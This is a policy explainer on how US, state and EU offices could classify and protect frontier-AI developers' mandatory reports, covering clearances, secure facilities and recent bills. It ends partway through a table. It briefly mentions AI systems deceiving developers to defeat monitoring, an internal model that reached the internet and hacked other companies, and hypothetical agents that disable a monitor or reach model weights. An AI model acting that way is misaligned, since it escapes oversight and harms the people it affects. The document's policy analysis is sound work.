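# Security clearances and secure facilities for government bodies that receive reports on frontier AI development

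## What AI developers would report, to whom, and how governments protect secrets

Governments have begun to require AI developers to hand over confidential documents about their most advanced models. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which train frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems of their day. Their staff use these models before the public can, and increasingly use them for AI research, including writing code, running experiments and helping to choose which experiments to run. Outsiders see little of this work, and lawmakers who want to know how far it has gone have mostly chosen private reporting to a government office.

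Here, a "report" is any confidential document that a developer gives a government about its frontier models or internal AI research, from a quarterly risk summary to a notice that something has gone wrong. The receiving body is the office that collects, reads and stores these reports. Most candidates are civilian offices whose main work isn't keeping secrets, such as a commerce department, a state emergency agency, a state financial regulator or a branch of the European Commission. To hold reports safely, such an office needs a decision on what to classify, staff with security clearances, secure rooms, protected networks and storage that can withstand attack.

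### What a report could contain

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a study for the think tank Institute for Progress, sorted the information that outsiders would want into five categories:

1. General AI capabilities and the science behind them, such as how well internal models handle long or messy tasks, how capability grows with computing power, and how much each part of training contributes.
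2. Capabilities that bear on AI research, such as test scores in software and hardware engineering, in proposing and running experiments, and in managing a research programme.
3. The company's own automation. This covers changes in the number of human researchers and in their use of AI, the size of the tasks they delegate and how often a human checks the result, the computing power that goes to experiments AI designed, the data used in training, and the gap between internal and released models.
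4. Risk management practices, and incidents that arise from automated research.
5. Model behaviour specifications, the documents that set out the values and norms a developer trains its model to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish theirs.

The study mainly envisions developers publishing this information rather than filing it secretly. It argues that the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know the industry-wide technical figures, and that the public interest in company-level figures outweighs commercial worries. It recommends withholding some details of new breakthroughs, especially where foreign companies lack the same knowledge. If developers followed this advice, a body receiving their reports would mostly hold the unpublished details, which are the ones worth stealing. So far, developers publish only a little of what the study lists, and US law requires almost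 none of it.

The items carry different risks if they leak. A figure for the share of research that AI performs might embarrass a company or unsettle its investors, but a rival could not use it to build anything. The division of computing power between kinds of training would reveal more about how to build a model. One kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, and Fist and colleagues note that outsiders still poorly understand how its scale affects progress. A foreign intelligence service could use the gap between internal and released models to work out which company was most worth breaking into, and when.

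The five categories omit weaknesses in the protection of model weights, though these may be the most dangerous information a report could contain. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has the core of the model. Governments would learn of such weaknesses mainly through incident reports. A useful report of a break-in explains how the intruder got in, so another intruder could use it until the company fixes the weakness.

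### The federal bills

In January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to require frontier AI developers to report information to it privately. That September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent, but never finalised it.

The most detailed proposal since then is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with cosponsors including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive the developers' reports. The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places heavier duties on bigger companies.

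Four streams of sensitive paper would reach the new office:

- Large developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would send a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. The default interval is three months, though a developer and the Under Secretary could agree on another. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
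- Any frontier developer would report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. The term covers unauthorised access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model's deception of its own developer to defeat monitoring in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.
- Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, would hire a licensed outside verifier. At least every six months the verifier would send the Under Secretary an assessment that includes any weaknesses it had found.
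- Developers that black out parts of their published documents would send the Under Secretary the unredacted versions.

On the default schedule, a single very large developer would produce at least six documents a year, even if nothing went wrong. The redaction rule may matter more for security than the number of documents. Companies could black out passages to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity or national security, so the office would accumulate the passages that companies had judged unsafe to publish.

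The bill's reporting section requires the Under Secretary to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to people with a specific need to know. That clause does not set a classification level or specify what rooms or networks must be used. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the risk summaries and incident reports, and each one who did so would hold another copy. The bill lets the Under Secretary write rules for sending reports to them securely.

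Congress is unlikely to pass the bill as written. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) entry. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. Trahan is now reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so a revised version would have to start again.

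Trahan released an outline of her changes on 19 November. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Her outline would let stricter state laws survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains, and would set up an Office of AI Security inside the Commerce Department. Politico reports that her changes would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Those duties would change what the reports contain, because under the July text a developer could write an adequate summary of catastrophic risks without stating how much of its research is now done by AI. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so the wording of the new duties remains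 open.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a narrower bill introduced in June 2026, would require reports on models that a developer uses only internally. According to Fist and colleagues, one trigger is an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", an ability to materially speed up or automate AI research. The developer would have to report this even if nobody had been harmed and there had been no security breach.

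### State and European recipients

California's SB 53 already imposes some reporting duties. It covers models above the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The federal bill's quarterly summary requirement closely follows this provision.

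New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires safety disclosures and incident reports and creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services. Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance with its frontier-AI safeguards from 2028, the first state to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

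Fist and colleagues point out that neither the California nor the New York law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. They also say that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose a 2026 incident in which a model it was using internally reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

The choice between the July bill and Trahan's outline therefore affects how secure the reports would be. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill, from Rep. Trahan's office, names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the kind of law the bill was meant to displace. Had the bill passed, one federal office would have held most of the reports. If the stricter state laws survive, offices in Washington, Sacramento and New York will hold similar reports, and information held in more than one office will be only as secure as the least secure office holding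 it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Developers that have signed the Act's code of practice also send the office their safety frameworks and a report on each such model. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Developers' duties under the Act apply mainly to models they place on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that only the developer's own researchers use.

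### CAISI and the Super Intelligence Force

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, has more practice handling unreleased models than any other US office. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though the older name is still more familiar.

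CAISI's access to companies rests on voluntary agreements. In May 2026, its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. These added to earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements provide for information-sharing and for testing in classified environments, but they do not require companies to report, and a company could leave them.

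CAISI would have to be built up considerably before it could hold reports from the whole industry. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026). It has no permanent director, so the head of NIST fills in, and it has stopped publishing its research. Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop noted in June in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That draft would have authorised CAISI and allowed it $100 million a year. Fist and colleagues recommend at least $84 million, in line with an earlier Institute for Progress plan for 184 staff. The FRONTIER Act gives the reports to the new under secretary, so CAISI might not receive them at all.

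It has also become less clear who sees what CAISI learns. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it money and prominence. An informal reporting line also makes it hard for a developer deciding what to hand over to know in advance who will read a document.

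The White House's Super Intelligence Force is working on reporting. Trump announced the force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, on 4 October (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). At its first meeting, it set up committees, including one on reporting and response mechanisms, according to Asianet Newsable. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites media accounts of a charter that proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards.

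The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* that the Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. That puts its findings in early 2027. Clayton's other job could affect the outcome. The intelligence agencies already have the secure rooms and networks that a new Commerce office would have to build or borrow. That is one reason to route the most sensitive reports through those agencies, though companies and state governments may well see it as a reason not to.

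### The machinery for protecting secrets

American agencies classify national security secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much harm disclosure could do. A lower category, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), covers unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. A company's trade secrets often become CUI once an agency holds them.

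| Marking | Test | What a reader needs | Usual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUI | A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires protection | A lawful government purpose | Unclassified network with added safeguards |
| Confidential | Disclosure could damage national security | Clearance at this level or above, and need to know | Usually a Secret network |
| Secret | Disclosure could cause serious damage | Secret clearance or above, and need to know | Secret network |
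| Top Secret | Disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage | Top Secret clearance and need to know | Top Secret network |

The word "confidential" can mean either private or formally classified. A developer that submits a report "confidentially" under the FRONTIER Act expects the government to keep it private, but the report may not be classified. If an official marked it Confidential in the formal sense, a different set of rules would apply. Other governments use different classification levels. Britain uses Official, Secret and Top Secret, while EU institutions have four levels, the lowest of which is Restricted.

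A security clearance is a formal finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. For most federal agencies, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) first investigates the person's background. To see particular information, a cleared person must also need it for their work. This "need to know" requirement limits the damage that any one disloyal or careless employee can do.

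Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is material derived from intelligence, such as an intercepted message or an agent's report, whose release could expose the source. It carries extra restrictions on top of its classification level, so readers need separate approval as well as a clearance. People read and discuss it in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building accredited for the purpose. The facility is built to keep sound and radio signals in, and visitors normally leave their phones outside.

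Network security can't stop a hidden microphone from recording a conversation, so the rooms where people discuss secrets also need protection. Asianet Newsable reported that the FBI recently arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge of planting an audio recorder in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. Prosecutors allege that the device was in a USB port behind a television, and that executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with government.

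The US government also separates its computer networks by classification level. The Defense Department's SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret and SCI. Neither connects freely to the public internet, and staff must use a controlled transfer to move files between networks. An analyst may therefore have two or three computers on one desk, or have to walk to another room to read a document.

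### One imagined report

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, sends the Commerce Department its quarterly summary. In the opening pages, Larkfield reports that AI systems now design most of its experiments, shows how it divides its computing power, and compares its best internal model with the one it sells. Rivals would like to have this information, but no official has classified it. The department marks the pages as controlled unclassified information (CUI) and stores them on its protected unclassified network. An analyst without a clearance can read them if her work requires it.

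Further on, Larkfield reports that one of its AI agents reached the server that holds the model weights. The agent got in through an unrepaired flaw in software that several other developers also use. If the law lets an official classify this passage and he marks it Secret, it has to come off the ordinary network, and the analyst can no longer open it until she has a Secret clearance. A colleague who works on chip exports cannot read it either, even though he has a Top Secret clearance, because his job gives him no need to know.

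An intelligence agency then adds a page warning that a foreign intelligence service has been looking for the same flaw. The page is SCI because it could reveal how the agency found out. Anyone reading the warning alongside Larkfield's summary must do so in a SCIF, on the Top Secret network, with the extra approval SCI requires. A state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports would probably see only the opening pages. Larkfield's head of security could repair the flaw that afternoon, but may not have the clearance to be told that anyone is looking for it.

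## Deciding which reports to classify

Before an official could mark part of Larkfield's summary Secret, a lawyer would have to determine whether the government can classify something a private company wrote. Usually it can't, because American officials classify the government's own information. A company's research notes don't become state secrets just because they would be useful to a foreign intelligence service. The answer is less clear for a report that the law requires a company to write and send to a government office.

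### When officials can classify a company's report

Most classification in the United States follows Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama issued in 2009. Information has to meet four conditions:

1. An official with "original classification authority", the power to decide that something is secret in the first place, makes the decision.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it or had someone produce it, or controls it.
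3. The information belongs to one of eight listed subjects. For AI reports the likeliest are intelligence, scientific and technological matters that relate to national security, and vulnerabilities in systems or infrastructure that relate to it.
4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

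Private work usually fails the ownership-or-control condition. Obama's order, like an earlier Clinton order, defines "control" as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it, and no agency originates a developer's report. The better argument for classifying the report is that the developer produced it for the government, since the developer would not have written it otherwise. That argument fits a quarterly risk summary that follows a statutory list of topics much better than it fits an attached internal memo that the company's engineers wrote for each other.

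President Carter's 1978 order barred officials from classifying a product of private research that drew on no classified information unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The current order does not state this rule, and courts have not yet ruled on AI reports. Officials can probably classify the government's copy of a mandatory report and anything they write about it, but not the company's own records of the same facts. Larkfield's engineers, most of whom lack clearances, could therefore keep discussing the training run even if the government classified its own description of it.

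The order also limits what officials with classification authority may classify. They can't classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. They can't use classification to hide lawbreaking, spare anyone embarrassment or restrain competition, and if they have significant doubt about the need to classify information, they must leave it unclassified. Under these rules, a figure showing that AI now does most of a company's research would probably stay unclassified, even if it embarrassed the company. A discovery about how models learn is harder to judge, since it could be both basic science and a military advantage.

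An official may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that meets the order's tests and that no item reveals alone. Suppose five developers each report how they divide their computing power and how many people can access their model weights. Each answer might need only CUI protection, but a table of all the answers could show a foreign intelligence service which company is furthest ahead and easiest to steal from. A searchable database of every report could therefore be classified even if no document in it was, so the receiving body should decide whether to classify the database before building it.

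Few officials can decide to classify a report. A presidential order of December 2009 gave the Secretary of Commerce authority to classify information up to Secret, so the FRONTIER Act's proposed Under Secretary would need a written delegation or would have to ask the Secretary. State offices have no power to classify under the federal order. Analysts don't need that authority to repeat information that someone else has already classified, but they have to carry over its marking. For example, if an analyst copies a sentence from a classified intelligence warning into a summary of Larkfield's report, the summary is classified too.

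### Two laws that reach private work

Congress has twice gone further than the executive order. The Atomic Energy Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. The category applies no matter who owns the information. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even in a private laboratory.

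The government has seldom used this power against private parties. In 1979 it won a temporary injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had put together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers that an Australian company had developed privately.

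Restricted Data would cover little of what AI developers report. But it could cover a safety test in which a model gave useful answers about weapon design, and the developer's copy of those answers would be as restricted as the government's. A receiving body should therefore tell developers not to send transcripts of such tests through its ordinary channel.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent and Trademark Office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order can cover an invention in which the government has no property interest. It lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. An inventor who breaks an order risks two years in prison, and the owner of the invention can claim compensation.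 Roughly 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

This act would apply to few AI training methods, because developers tend to keep their best methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents. Congress could write a similar law for AI research, but it would restrict what scientists may publish about their own work, and the government would have to defend it under the First Amendment. None of the reporting laws and bills described earlier contains such a restriction.

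### Protecting reports without classifying them

A receiving body can protect a report strictly without classifying it. American agencies have several regimes for protecting unclassified information, most of them written for other industries, and the EU has its own rule for AI.

| Regime | What it covers | What it requires | Fit with mandatory AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUI | Company trade secrets and other sensitive unclassified information | Markings, a lawful government purpose for every reader, physical barriers, and at least moderate-level federal computer security | Available now |
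| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information | Security information that companies volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security | Training and need to know for readers, no release under open-records laws, and limits on use in lawsuits and regulation | Poor, because the submission must be voluntary |
| Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information | Security assessments and plans that high-risk chemical plants had to file | Training, need to know, secure storage, and no release under open-records laws | A useful model, but limited to chemicals |
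| Safeguards Information | Security arrangements for nuclear plants and materials | Fingerprinting, a criminal-history check, a finding of trustworthiness, need to know, locked containers and isolated computers | A useful model, but limited to nuclear sites |
| Freedom-of-information exemptions | Government records that a member of the public requests | Nothing about storage or staff; they let an agency refuse release | Available now, and needed with CUI |
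| Article 78 of the EU AI Act | Information that authorities obtain under the Act | Requests for strictly necessary data only, effective cybersecurity, and deletion once the data is no longer needed | Applies to the AI Office now |

CUI is the natural starting point, but it gives limited protection. An employee who leaks a company's trade secrets can lose the job and spend up to a year in prison, but that penalty comes from the Trade Secrets Act, not the marking. The marking also doesn't entitle an agency to refuse a freedom-of-information request. The agency needs an exemption, usually Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use in 2019, when it held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that commercial information counts as confidential at least where its owner treats it as private and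 the government has promised to do the same. A receiving body should make that promise in writing on the form developers use to submit reports. States with their own copies need their own exemptions, and California's SB 53 includes one for the reports it requires.

Critical-infrastructure information must be submitted voluntarily to be protected. A developer that voluntarily told Homeland Security about a weakness could get strong protection, including a limit on regulators' use of what it disclosed, but oddly, it would not get that protection if the FRONTIER Act compelled it to report the same weakness.

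The chemical rules are a better precedent, because they covered private companies that had to report their own weaknesses to the government in writing. Congress let the programme's authority lapse in 2023, and intruders broke into the system that held such files in 2024. The nuclear rules are stricter, and they apply to power companies as well as officials. Isolated computers and background checks give Safeguards Information much of the protection of a Secret document, but a plant's security manager can read it without a clearance. A similar category for information about the security of model weights would suit AI developers well, but Congress would have to create it.

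Unlike the American regimes, Article 78 limits how much information officials collect and how long they keep it. American agencies generally can't delete records until an approved schedule allows it, so their stores tend to grow. If the AI Office's staff follow the rule, a break-in there would expose fewer old reports.

### Sorting five documents into tiers

A receiving body could sort its holdings into four tiers. Standard CUI would go to any analyst who needs it for work. Closely held CUI would go only to people on a named list, on a system cut off from the office's ordinary network. The CUI rules already allow an agency to restrict a document to named readers and to protect its own copies with more than the minimum computer security. Secret and Top Secret/SCI material would follow the usual rules for classified information.

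Suppose Larkfield sends four documents over a quarter, and an analyst at the receiving body writes a fifth.

| Document | Tier | Reason | What would change the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation metric: AI systems designed 70% of Larkfield's experiments | Standard CUI | It is commercially sensitive, but nobody could build or break anything with it | Down to public if Larkfield publishes the figure |
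| Incident report: an AI agent switched off a monitoring tool during an internal experiment | Closely held CUI | The steps would help someone else defeat the same tool | Down to standard CUI after the repair, or up to Secret if the tool also guards government systems |
| Novel training method that halves the computing power a model needs | Closely held CUI | A rival state could use it, but Larkfield owns it and the government's power to classify it is doubtful | Up to Secret if the government paid for the work, or down if another company publishes the method |
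| Weight-security weakness: a contractor's account can copy the whole model | Secret | A foreign state could steal the model, and the security of such systems is one of the order's listed subjects | Down to closely held CUI once Larkfield closes the account and checks for similar ones |
| Cross-company comparison of capability and security | Secret | It shows which developer is the best target, and the government wrote it | Up to Top Secret/SCI if it draws on such intelligence |

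The comparison is the easiest of the five to classify because a government analyst wrote it and the compilation rule covers it, even though the reports it draws on are unclassified. The training method is the hardest. Officials would have to argue that Larkfield produced its description of the method for the government, and even if they won, the company's scientists could still publish the method or take it to a competitor. The office could avoid much of the problem by asking how much the method improved performance and leaving the details of the method out of the report.

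Marking the weight-security weakness Secret is defensible only if it doesn't delay the repair. Larkfield already knows about the weakness, and its staff can fix it using their own records. The order lets an official set the classification to end at a specific event, such as confirmed repair.

Larkfield wouldn't know all these tiers when it sent its reports, so the first person to open each submission should hold a clearance and work on the isolated system. If an uncleared analyst opened the weight-security report on the ordinary network first, technicians might have to wipe every machine the report had reached.

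### What happened when AI testing became classified in 2026

The United States has already classified part of its AI assessment, though this applies to tests of models and not to reports on internal research. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

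Officials also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The government's access is subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements, and a receiving body's rules would have to cover much the same subjects. The order states that its section on models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

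The order uses the word "classified" only once, to describe the benchmarking process, but according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold is classified too. The White House finished the framework on time but declined to publish it, and an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August the administration met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to go over the framework. Fortune (2026) reported afterwards that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

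Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government agreed to a narrower request in September, then refused on 30 October to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 30 records it found, totalling 60 pages. These included the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, which the government withheld partly on national security grounds.

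That ground, Exemption 1, applies only to properly classified records. If officials classified the framework after the request arrived, Obama's order required a document-by-document review that a senior official directed or personally took part in. The refusal letter warned of "grave damage" to national security, wording that falls between the tests for Secret and Top Secret. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

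Most of the withheld records are directly relevant to company reports. Twenty-eight of them are messages to AI companies that name the partners cleared for early access. The government justifies withholding them by saying it drew the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. Private parties supplied the lists, but officials wrote the messages, which gives the government a much stronger claim to have produced the information. A developer's quarterly figures could become classified in the same way if an analyst put them in a letter.

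Within days of the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they put the order into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials resented Cairncross's influence and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI already did. OpenAI pressed the administration to preserve the centre's role.

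The halt was incomplete. In July CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and NIST (2026) posted results for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which it updated in August. That page reports that Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, and concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone gave it access. These findings concern cyber capability, the subject of the classified benchmark. Officials may have judged that revealing a Chinese model's abilities would do the United States little harm.

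Even that work narrowed before CAISI stopped publishing its research. In an August letter, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked the Commerce Secretary why CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

### Arguments for and against secrecy

Supporters of classification argue first that it protects reports from theft. Foreign intelligence services would want reports on the best American models, and agencies must use isolated networks, secure rooms and vetted staff to handle classified material. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish, but he acknowledged the danger of adversaries stealing American technology and the value of the NSA's expertise (Budd, 2026).

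Marking a report classified doesn't stop a thief, and an office can put unclassified reports on an isolated system too. Classification doesn't reliably stop insiders either. WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The company also keeps its own copy of the information, which may be easier to steal. Still, agencies tend to fund what the rules require, and isolated storage for unclassified reports is easy to cut from a budget.

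Supporters' second reason for classifying reports is that leaks would carry heavier criminal penalties. Mishandling national defence information can bring up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act, while an official who discloses a trade secret faces up to one year. The gap is smaller for spies, because stealing trade secrets for a foreign government already carries up to 15 years. Classification would therefore most deter government employees from leaking reports to journalists or competitors, but employees who want to expose wrongdoing would face the same threat.

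The need to combine reports with intelligence is a stronger reason to classify them. An analyst can't properly assess Larkfield's weakness without knowing whether anyone is trying to exploit it, and that knowledge may be SCI. But only the combined document needs the higher marking. Officials can mark each paragraph separately and put the intelligence in an annex, so that more people can still read Larkfield's original report.

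Opponents of classification worry most that fewer people will be able to read the reports. If the first report on a dangerous incident is Secret, an AI specialist without a clearance can't check it, and neither can most staff in a state office. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu makes the related criticism that under the 2026 order, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

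Liu would remedy this by bringing in cleared outsiders. Federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. They could check both the government's tests and its interpretation of classified reports. This would add time and cost, and it would bring in only experts who work at those centres or can get a clearance.

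Classification also reduces public scrutiny. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get early access, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. Developers' reports would mostly be private even without classification, so classifying them would reduce scrutiny less. Still, an office can publish a summary of unclassified reports after consulting the companies, but it must put classified reports through declassification first.

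Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to "hide how the program works" (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026). A receiving body could likewise publish its tiers, its handling rules and the number of reports it receives, while keeping the reports themselves secret. Close ties to intelligence agencies needn't prevent disclosure. The UK AI Security Institute appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director, yet OpenAI and Anthropic's published model documents describe vulnerabilities that the institute found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

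Classification can also leave a company unable to discuss what the government concluded from the company's report. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that, because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold and can't comment on the criteria as they could on an ordinary federal rule. It also warns that a foreign developer may face objections at home to submitting a model to an American intelligence agency. The 2026 order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and giving a few staff security clearances would help with American firms. For urgent security problems, a short unclassified instruction may be enough. An official can tell Larkfield which component to repair and by when without revealing how the government learned that someone was looking for it.

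## Getting staff cleared and how long it takes

The Commerce Department has to sponsor the analyst who lost access to part of Larkfield's report before she can apply for a clearance, and several offices then handle her case. In early 2026, Secret cases took an average of a little under three months and Top Secret cases about five, excluding the slowest tenth.

### From job description to clearance

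The department first enters the post's duties into the government's Position Designation Tool, which rates how much harm a person in that job could do. A post with Secret access needs a moderate-tier investigation, while one with Top Secret or SCI access needs a high-tier one, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The analyst may face a second investigation later if officials set the level too low, and she waits longer than her job requires if they set it too high. The department can also forgo a clearance if it decides that she can do her work with unclassified reports alone.

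She then completes Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, foreign relatives and contacts, debts, arrests and drug use. Citizenship, drug use and shareholdings cause particular trouble for AI specialists. Officials at five agencies told GAO that people usually take three to ten days to fill in the form, and another two to five if they have to correct it. The analyst can withdraw, the department can return the form, and DCSA can reject an incomplete package. The Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of clearance reform, reported in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that DCSA rejected 2.9% of packages between April and June 2026, and that rejections took an average of 12.5 days to resolve.

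DCSA carries out about 95% of the federal government's background investigations. It checks criminal, credit and other records, and for a Top Secret clearance its investigators also interview the analyst and people who know her. DCSA collects the facts but doesn't decide whether to clear her. The case can still take months longer if DCSA can't get a record, and she can end the case by refusing to cooperate.

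The decision, called adjudication, belongs to the department's own security officials. They apply the thirteen guidelines of Security Executive Agent Directive 4:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- personal conduct, criminal conduct and sexual behaviour
- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- past handling of protected information, use of information technology and outside activities

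Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and circumstances that reduce it. A large unpaid debt counts against the analyst, for example, but less so if it came from a medical emergency and she is repaying it. Adjudicators weigh her whole record, and if they still have doubts they must refuse the clearance. She would then get written reasons and a chance to reply and appeal. Courts rarely review the merits of the decision, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that it belongs to the executive branch.

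Access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) requires a separate decision by the head of an intelligence agency or a delegate. The Commerce Department is not an intelligence agency, so it would normally have to nominate an employee to one. That agency could refuse the nomination or ask for a polygraph test. Nominations can also be slow. At a March 2026 meeting of the federal advisory committee on industrial security, an industry member complained that problems with the military departments' SCI nominations had gone unresolved for over a year (NISPPAC, 2026).

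Once she has her clearance, the analyst signs a nondisclosure agreement, and her manager confirms that she needs to see the particular reports. The government then enrols her in continuous vetting, which automatically checks criminal, financial and other records for as long as she holds the post. The department can suspend her access while it investigates an alert, even one that turns out to be harmless.

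DCSA estimates that continuous vetting reveals problems three years earlier in high-risk posts and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones than the old periodic reinvestigations. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for late 2025 gives those estimates and reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred people each quarter. At that rate, an office with 50 cleared staff would have about two alerts a year.

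### How long cases take

The latest official figures mix two methods of calculating average times. Agencies have traditionally reported the average for the fastest 90% of cases, but in mid-2026 the council began including every case.

| Measure | Period | Secret level | Top Secret level | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
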